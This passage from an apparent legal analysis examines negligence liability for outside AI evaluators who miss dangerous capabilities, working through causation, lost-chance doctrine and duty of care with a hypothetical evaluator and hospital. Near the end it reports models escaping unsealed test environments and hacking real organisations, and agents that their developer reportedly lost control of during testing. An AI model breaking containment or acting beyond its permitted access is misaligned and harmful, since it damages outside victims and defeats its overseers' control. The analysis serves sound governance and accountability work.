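Estimates written down before an evaluator signs her report can protect her against hindsight, but experiments by the American economist W. Kip Viscusi suggest that they also carry a risk. As Jaeger summarises them, people acting as jurors often awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, against companies that had explicitly weighed the cost of a safety measure against the harm it would prevent. This is the kind of reasoning the Hand formula requires.

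Viscusi also found that people asked to make business decisions themselves often chose precautions that cost more than they were worth. Judges' answers to similar questions were more consistent with the economic analysis than lay people's, but substantial minorities of judges departed from it.

The awards concerned punishment rather than breach, and the companies were deciding whether to protect people from their own activities. An evaluator who writes that another month of training would cost too much for its expected yield is not selling the dangerous model, so jurors may be less angry with her. But the hospital's lawyer would certainly read the sentence aloud. The safest record would explain what the extra test was likely to reveal and why, so that price was not the only stated reason for stopping. The calculation would probably help Ana more than hurt her before an English judge, since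 the Bolitho qualification requires her experts to have weighed the risks.

### When nobody can predict the verdict

If jurors ignore costs and judges weigh them inconsistently, evaluators will not know what standard they have to meet. This uncertainty can lead to too much care, as when Shavell's doctor orders an unnecessary test because a court can verify it. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Richard Craswell and John Calfee, 1986) shows that it can also lead to too little.

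They argue that being more careful benefits a person in two ways. Accidents become rarer, and a court becomes less likely to find against her when one happens. The second benefit is private and can push her to take more care than is worthwhile for society. But if courts sometimes let careless people off, she does not expect to pay for all the harm she causes, which weakens her reason to be careful. Slight uncertainty about how courts will rule tends to produce too much care, because a little more care greatly lowers her risk of losing. Great uncertainty tends to produce too little, because the verdict hardly depends on what she does.

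In Shavell's example of care and accidents, moderate care is best for society, at a total cost of 13. The table adds invented probabilities that a court will hold the person liable after an accident. The person's own expected cost is the cost of care plus that probability multiplied by the expected loss.

| Care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Liable, fairly predictable court | Her expected cost | Liable, erratic court | Her expected cost |
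|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 100% | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10 | 40% | 7 | 35% | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8 | 5% | 6.4 | 30% | 8.4 |

With the fairly predictable court, she does best with high care, which is too much. With the erratic court, she does best with none.

Courts would probably be fairly predictable about the settled minimum, such as working tools and a clear statement of what access the evaluator had, so evaluators might document those points to excess. Courts would be much less predictable about how much testing is enough, because two experts using the Hand formula could assign the same test values that differ by a factor of thousands. An evaluator might therefore reasonably conclude that another month of work would do little to protect her from liability. The Bolam test would reduce this uncertainty for anyone who could find respectable colleagues to support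 her.

### Doctors who moved towards the national average

Michael Frakes found evidence in 2013 that professionals respond to the legal standard. American states used to judge doctors by local custom, and many later changed to a national standard. In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, Frakes compared how often doctors used various treatments and diagnostic procedures before and after the change. The gap between a state's rate and the national rate shrank by 30 to 50%. He found no accompanying change in patients' health.

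This is better evidence of behaviour than experiments with hypothetical cases, because the doctors were treating real patients. It suggests that a legal standard based on custom makes people's practice more alike but not necessarily better, since some may conform by doing less. If courts measured evaluators against the field's usual practice, those who test very little would have a reason to improve, but Ben would have less reason to keep spending a month on training. The T.J. Hooper rule reduces that danger because following the usual practice is not a complete defence.

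Evaluators may respond more slowly than doctors to a change in the legal standard. A doctor's insurer and hospital have lawyers who tell her when the law changes, and she performs the same procedures often enough to adjust. Evaluators have no settled legal standard to follow.

### Whether the threat of liability stops people looking

In Shavell's models, a liability rule can affect whether people investigate a danger. Ramakrishnan (2026) raises this problem in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* while defending negligence as the main basis of liability for companies that build general-purpose AI models. He prefers it to strict liability partly because it takes more account of the benefits of a risky activity to other people. He also wants courts to strengthen it, for example by letting a claimant put her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless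 if a model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime.

But he argues that under any version of liability, the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new and poorly understood risks, which society depends on them to discover. He therefore calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and wants regulation under which government institutions or neutral outside experts check that developers are investigating properly.

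The argument does not transfer directly to an outside evaluator. A developer can sell a model without looking hard for its dangers, and an alarming internal report may later become evidence against the developer, whereas looking for dangers is the evaluator's job. Nobody can accuse Ana of missing the hacking ability if she reports it, so the threat of a claim over a missed capability gives her a reason to search harder and to report doubtful results as dangers. That could produce more false alarms, which mostly cost the developer money, and a developer who disliked them could choose another evaluator next time.

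The discouragement could still affect her testing in other ways. A developer that fears what a thorough test might reveal can give her ten days instead of ten weeks, or refuse to let her train the model. Ana might also write less down, since a note that the model nearly succeeded would help the hospital prove that she should have kept testing. She might refuse to test for the most catastrophic abilities, where a single mistake could bankrupt her. Or she might describe her tests so narrowly that nobody could rely on them when deciding whether to release a model. A careful evaluator should state the limits of her tests honestly, but a report that states only limits is of little use to a regulator.

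The most serious loss would probably be retesting, which could supply the records of yield that courts need. An evaluator who retests an old model with a better method may discover that her own report was wrong and create the dated proof a claimant needs, whereas the mistake may never come to light if she leaves the model alone.

American federal courts do not let claimants use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that owners are not afraid to make them. A comparable rule for retests would encourage evaluators to check their own work. It would also exclude some of the hospital's best evidence, unless it allowed other testers' findings.

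## Whether a careless evaluation can be linked to a loss and to a claimant

If the judge admits the retests and finds that Ana was careless, the hospital has still proved only breach. It must also show that she owed it a duty of care and that her carelessness caused its loss. If claimants nearly always fail on those points, it hardly matters whether courts judge evaluators by professional opinion, custom or the Hand formula, because careless evaluators will rarely pay damages.

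### Two events that never happened

To prove causation, the hospital must show that a better test would have found the hacking ability and that the finding would have prevented the break-in. The second point requires evidence that the developer would have withheld the model or blocked the misuse, and that the criminal would not have got in anyway, perhaps with a competitor's model.

Once a criminal has used the ability, nobody has to estimate q, the chance that the model had it. But d, the chance that the extra test would have found it, and r, the chance that the finding would have changed the release decision, are as uncertain as before. In the worked example for the Hand formula, d was 30% and r was 50%, so the omitted test had a 15% chance of stopping the attack, even if the developer's response was certain to work. A civil claimant must show a chance of more than 50%. Under the formula,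 Ana should have run the test, but the victims of the attack could not prove that omitting it had harmed them.

The hospital can strengthen its case by choosing carefully which omitted test to base its claim on. Suppose later testers run the same model with Ana's scaffold and find that it succeeds in 2% of attempts. Twenty more attempts would have had about a 33% chance of producing a success, and 200 would have had a 98% chance. At the $10 per attempt that AISI reported, 200 attempts cost about $2,000 per task. The hospital would argue that Ana should have made those 200 attempts, and it would have little trouble proving that they would have produced a success. That proof requires that the developer kept the old model and that the attempts are independent.

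Even then, if the developer had only a 50% chance of acting on the result, the tests would have had a 49% chance of preventing the attack.

### A developer who would have released the model anyway

Ana's lawyer might call an executive to say that the company would have released the model whatever she reported. The Florida Supreme Court considered this kind of argument in a medical case, *Saunders v. Dickens* (2014). A neurologist had failed to diagnose a patient's compressed spinal cord, and the patient lost the use of his limbs and later died. The patient's neurosurgeon, who was also a defendant at the time, testified that he would not have operated even if he had known of the compression (Stein 2014, *Evidential Damage*). The jury found for the neurologist.

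The court held that a careless doctor cannot escape liability by having a later doctor testify that proper care would have changed nothing. The Florida Supreme Court ruled similar testimony inadmissible in *Cantore v. West Boca Medical Center, Inc.* (2018).

A judge who followed Florida's approach would disregard the executive's evidence. But both doctors in Saunders owed a duty of care to the same patient, whereas it is disputed whether a developer owes a duty to a hospital that a criminal attacks. Bolitho is no closer to the developer's situation, since it concerned what the defendant's own doctor would or should have done.

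The executive may also be unwilling to testify. Stein points out that the neurosurgeon had an obvious motive to say that he would have done nothing differently. A developer would usually have the opposite motive, because admitting that it would have released a model it knew could hack would badly damage its defence if the hospital sued it too. It would rather say that it trusted Ana and would have held the model back, which is the evidence the hospital needs against her.

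English law may help the hospital with this step. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a House of Lords case, Lord Hoffmann explained that a claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities what she or the defendant would have done. If the outcome depended on somebody else, she may recover for the loss of the chance that that person would have acted in her favour. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), for example, a solicitor's carelessness deprived a client of the chance to negotiate a better deal.

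If the better test had a 60% chance of finding the ability and the developer had a 50% chance of acting on that finding, the hospital would have proved the first step and could claim half its loss. Under the ordinary rule, it would recover nothing because the combined chance is only 30%. Lord Hoffmann said that the distinction between the two rules rests on policy and that most of the successful claims were for financial loss, so a court might not extend partial recovery to a cyberattack, particularly if patients were hurt.

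### Paying for a lost chance

Malcolm Gregg's doctor carelessly told him that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months, cutting his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42% to 25%. The trial judge dismissed his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment, and the House of Lords upheld the decision by three votes to two.

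Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought this made the doctor's duty "hollow" for any patient whose chances were already below half. Lord Hoffmann answered that every illness has a definite cause, even if nobody can identify it, and that the law deals with ignorance through the burden of proof. In his view, this holds even when proof is impossible because nobody examined the patient at the time. He thought such a large change, with its consequences for insurers and the National Health Service, should be left to Parliament.

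An evaluator could rely on this directly, because the model's abilities were fixed when Ana tested it and, on Lord Hoffmann's reasoning, her failure to look further does not reduce what the hospital must prove. The hospital might reply that part of the outcome really was chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Courts do compensate people for losing a chance to win, as they did a woman whom the organisers of a beauty competition failed to call for interview. But that argument would cover only chance variation between individual attempts, not whether a different method would have worked.

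The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court took the opposite view of lost chances in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). A man had complained of stomach trouble from 1995. His doctor knew he was at high risk of stomach cancer but ordered no scan or endoscopy until 1999, when the disease was advanced. The man died that year. The jury found that he had had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was first careless, and awarded that share of the full damages of $875,000, or $328,125.

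The court treated the lost chance as an injury in itself. The family still had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the doctor's carelessness had reduced the man's chance of survival, but not that he would probably have lived.

The court limited its decision to medical malpractice, and two of its reasons count against the hospital. Doctors have reliable survival statistics for many diseases, while evaluators have only scattered experiments on how often a better method finds something. Doctors also undertake to give their patients the best chance they can, whereas Ana made the hospital no promise.

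The court's other reasons also favour the hospital. The old rule left patients with poor odds unprotected however careless their doctors were, and an extra AI test will often have less than an even chance of preventing an attack. The rule also put the loss on the person least able to prevent it, and the hospital had no more control over Ana's testing than the patient had over his doctor's.

### Blaming the evaluator for the missing proof

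Ana partly caused this difficulty of proof, because the hospital would know what further training revealed if she had done it. Porat and Stein (1999), in *Liability Under Uncertainty*, argue that anyone who carelessly makes a case harder to prove should be liable for what they call evidential damage.

One of their examples comes from an American case. Two hunters carelessly fire at the same time with identical ammunition, and one shot hits a man, who cannot show whose it was. They argue that each hunter has either injured him or, by firing, destroyed his means of proving who did, so each should be liable at least for the loss of proof. In the actual case, the court made the hunters show which of them was innocent.

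In another of Porat and Stein's examples, a delay in surgery cuts a patient's chance of recovery from 75% to 25%. Of 100 such patients, 75 do not recover, and 50 of those would have recovered with prompt surgery. If a patient does not recover, there is therefore a 67% chance that the delay is the reason, but compensation for the lost chance would cover only 50% of his loss. *Loss of Chance, Probabilistic Cause, and Damage Calculations* (2013) likewise argues that the Massachusetts court and courts in several other states calculate these damages wrongly.

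How a court measures the chance would make a very large difference in an AI case. The table assumes that the hospital lost $20 million. As in the worked example, the omitted test had a 15% chance of leading the developer to stop the attack, and the attack had a 1% chance of happening.

| Approach | What the court measures | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof | Whether the test would probably have prevented the attack | Nothing |
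| Lost chance, as in Matsuyama | How much the test would have cut the risk beforehand: 15% of 1% | $30,000 |
| Evidential damage, paid in proportion | The chance, now that the attack has happened, that the test would have stopped it | $3 million |
| Evidential damage, with the burden of proof on Ana | Whether Ana can show that the test would probably not have helped | Nothing if the judge accepts the 15% figure; $20 million if the judge cannot tell |

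The advantage of proportional payment over the other approaches is that it gives Ana the incentive the Hand formula assumes. In the worked example, if she had to pay 15% of all the victims' losses, skipping the test would add an average of $300,000 to her liability, equal to the benefit of running it. Under the ordinary standard of proof, skipping it would add nothing. The match between liability and benefit is only theoretical if the evaluator's assets are far smaller than the damages.

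Shifting the burden of proof decides the case only when the judge cannot tell which side is right, so Ana would still win if her experts could show that further testing usually finds nothing. The shift might matter a great deal for a new method, though, because we know so little about d.

The evidential damage doctrine remains mostly a proposal. Porat and Stein acknowledged in the 1990s that American and English courts generally gave no remedy for evidential damage, apart from exceptional cases typically involving deliberate destruction of evidence. A *Book Review* of their later book on the subject calls the doctrine their "novel creation". Stein thought in 2014 that the Florida court had come very close to adopting it in Saunders.

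Courts are more likely to act when records are missing. Porat and Stein cite decisions in Florida and Alaska that held careless record-keeping against medical providers. If Ana had deleted her transcripts, a court might hold that against her too, especially if AB 1405's record-keeping duties applied to her work. An evaluator who expected this would have a reason to keep notes of near-successes that she might otherwise prefer not to have.

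A test that Ana never ran is a harder case, because nearly every claim about a missed capability involves a test that was not run. If omitting a test counted as evidential damage, an evaluator might have to disprove her responsibility for every attack that followed a careless test, including attacks that no test could have prevented. Porat and Stein's definition narrows the problem somewhat, because it excludes extra expense. If the developer has kept the model and the hospital can pay to run the test, Ana has destroyed little evidence. If the developer has deleted the model, the hospital may have a better complaint against the developer than against Ana.

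### Inspectors, certifiers and auditors

The hospital must first show that Ana owed it a duty of care. Courts have often considered whether someone who inspects something for one party owes a duty to another who is harmed by a mistake in the inspection.

The leading English decision about a certifier is Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine (1995). A cargo ship, the Nicholas H, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from a classification society, a private body that certifies ships, first called for permanent repairs but then let the ship sail after temporary ones. It sank within days. The cargo was worth about $6 million, and the law capped what its owners could recover from the shipowner at about $500,000, so they sued the society for the rest.

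The House of Lords assumed the surveyor had been careless and still found no duty of care, with one judge dissenting. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and a further claim would have upset that division and added another layer of insurance. Lord Steyn also worried that societies working for safety at sea would become defensive and avoid the riskiest ships.

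Three years later, in Perrett v Collins, the Court of Appeal held that an inspector did owe a duty to a stranger, a passenger injured when a kit-built light aircraft crashed. The inspector had certified the aircraft as fit to fly, and it could not lawfully have flown without his certificate. The passenger had also suffered bodily injury, and English courts protect people from bodily injury more readily than from loss of money or cargo.

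Under these decisions, a patient hurt when the hospital's systems failed would have a better claim than the hospital would have for its lost revenue. The patient's claim would still be weaker than the passenger's, because a developer generally does not need an outside evaluator's approval to release a model, and because a criminal's deliberate act comes between the evaluation and the injury. English courts seldom hold one person responsible for another's crime.

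American law has a rule that fits bystanders better. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, covers someone who agrees to do work for a client that she should recognise as necessary to protect others. She may be liable for physical harm to them if her carelessness increased the danger, if she took over a duty that her client owed them, or if somebody relied on her work. An evaluator who only reports on a model has probably not made it more dangerous, so the hospital would have to argue that the developer relied on her report or had handed over its own duty to test. The rule does not cover purely financial loss.

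The two American certifier cases show how much depends on what the certifier appeared to promise:

- In Sundance Cruises v American Bureau of Shipping (1993), a cruise ship hit a rock and sank soon after a classification society had certified her. Her owner sued the society for $264 million. The federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim, partly because the society had charged only $85,000, which suggested that nobody had meant it to insure the ship. The owner remained responsible for her condition.
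- In Hanberry v Hearst (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping magazine's seal of approval, then slipped on a vinyl floor and hurt herself. A California appeal court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher, which had lent its name to the shoes for its own profit and invited shoppers to trust it.

A developer that sued its evaluator would resemble the shipowner in Sundance, since it built the model and knows it better than any outsider. An evaluator that let developers advertise its approval to the public would be more like the magazine. METR has done a good deal to avoid that comparison by taking no payment and telling readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

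In cases against auditors, courts have mainly worried about how many people could sue. In Ultramares v Touche (1931), a lender relied on accountants' certification of an insolvent rubber importer's books. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because allowing it might expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", but it left open a claim for fraud. In Caparo v Dickman (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who had bought its shares relying on their report. The court reasoned that Parliament required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the company, not to guide people buying shares.

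A widely used AI model raises the same fear on a larger scale, because anyone with a computer network could become a claimant. The hospital is also in a weaker position than the lender or the investor in one respect, because it probably never read Ana's report. Its best answer is that a bystander never chooses whether to rely on anything, and that reliance matters mainly when people lose money on their own decisions.

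Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, give the example of an auditor who approves the AI in a self-driving car that later crashes. They leave open how far the auditor should be liable, but suggest exemptions or insurance because few people would do the work if the liability were too heavy.

### Refunds and discipline

A developer with a contract does not have the same difficulty proving duty. If Ana agreed to test with reasonable care and did not, she broke the contract, whether or not the model can hack. To recover a large sum, the developer would still have to prove that her carelessness caused its loss. But if her work was worthless, it might recover the fee it paid her.

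American contract law sometimes goes further. As Porat and Stein explain, if a breach makes it impossible to say what a contract would have been worth, the injured party may recover what it spent in reliance on the contract. The party in breach must then prove that the injured party would have lost money anyway. A court using this rule does not have to decide what a better test would have found.

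Refunds are a weak deterrent, though. Suppose Ana charged $150,000 and saved $80,000 by leaving out a test. If there is a one in ten chance that anybody discovers the omission, she would repay $15,000 on average. The developer may also be content with a short test that reassures its customers, or may have agreed to the limits in the contract. An evaluator that charges nothing has no fee to return.

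Professional discipline does not require proof of causation. A medical regulator can sanction a doctor whose carelessness hurt nobody, and a regulator of evaluators could likewise sanction a careless evaluator after reading the file on an evaluation. The standard of care would then matter in every evaluation the regulator inspected, including the many in which no capability ever comes to light.

No body currently has a general power to license evaluators and withdraw their licences. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl criticises a proposal under which governments would license verification organisations and could withdraw the licence of one that failed to meet their standards. Scholl doubts that this would be enough. The accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. Credit-rating agencies faced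 penalties years after doing the business that led to them, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. There are about a dozen established evaluators, so a regulator would have the same reason to be lenient.

### The tests that reached real organisations

In 2026 Irregular's tests harmed outsiders directly. Its staff were measuring the hacking skills of models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in environments that should have been sealed off from the internet but were not, and some models broke into real organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular traced all four companies' incidents to the same problem and told the companies in late July.

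Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference in London that human error and time pressure were to blame. According to Bloomberg, he said the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended" and that staff had fixed the fault the same day.

A court could apply all three tests to these facts without estimating what an unused test would have found.

**Professional opinion.** Lahav and Britain's AI Security Institute both argue that the best way to test some models may be to give them controlled access to the internet, so Irregular could probably find responsible experts to defend a decision to do so. But Irregular meant to isolate the models and failed, and the Bolam test gives little help to someone whose slip no colleague would call proper practice.

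**Custom.** Irregular had fallen short of its own plan, as Peat Marwick had fallen short of its own rules in the BarChris case. If other evaluators had been equally lax, a court could still find the whole field careless under the T.J. Hooper rule.

**Cost and benefit.** Checking before each test that the models could not reach the internet would have been a very small burden compared with the harm a hacking model could do on an open network. The same-day repair is weaker evidence of a small burden than it seems, because staff knew by then where to look. Time pressure does count as part of the burden, but a short check would hardly have delayed a test.

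Causation is also much simpler. If the isolation had worked, the models could not have reached the organisations, so nobody has to guess what a developer would have done with a report. No criminal came between Irregular's conduct and the harm. The duty is easier to establish because the victims would be complaining about harm done by Irregular's own activity, not about its failure to warn them of someone else's activity.

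A court might divide the blame between evaluator and developer, because OpenAI and Anthropic both described a misunderstanding with Irregular. It might reduce the damages of an organisation whose own security was poor, as Hand did for the barge owner whose bargee had gone ashore. Some victims may have lost little beyond the cost of investigating, which English courts might class as purely financial loss. A judge would also need technical details to decide who made the mistake, and Lahav has disclosed few.

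Irregular might learn from this without paying much. A spokesperson told Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the company was writing a guide to containing models during hacking tests. Later evaluators who ignored such a guide would find their omissions harder to defend.

### Who has been sued

Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in August whether any of the affected organisations were considering legal action, and none of them answered. News searches in early December turned up no such lawsuit.

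On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the developer OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

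The state is suing for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's rights, and for unfair competition. Neither claim requires the state to prove what a better evaluation would have found, or to trace a particular victim's loss to a particular careless act. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, but NPR describes the financial claim as one for damages.

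Bonta said when announcing the suit that the law was simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." That rule would cover an evaluator whose tests endanger outsiders, as Irregular's did, but would not obviously cover Ana, who tested safely and missed something. A state might still use its unfair competition law against an evaluator that misled the public about how thorough its tests were, without first having to identify an injured party such as a hospital.
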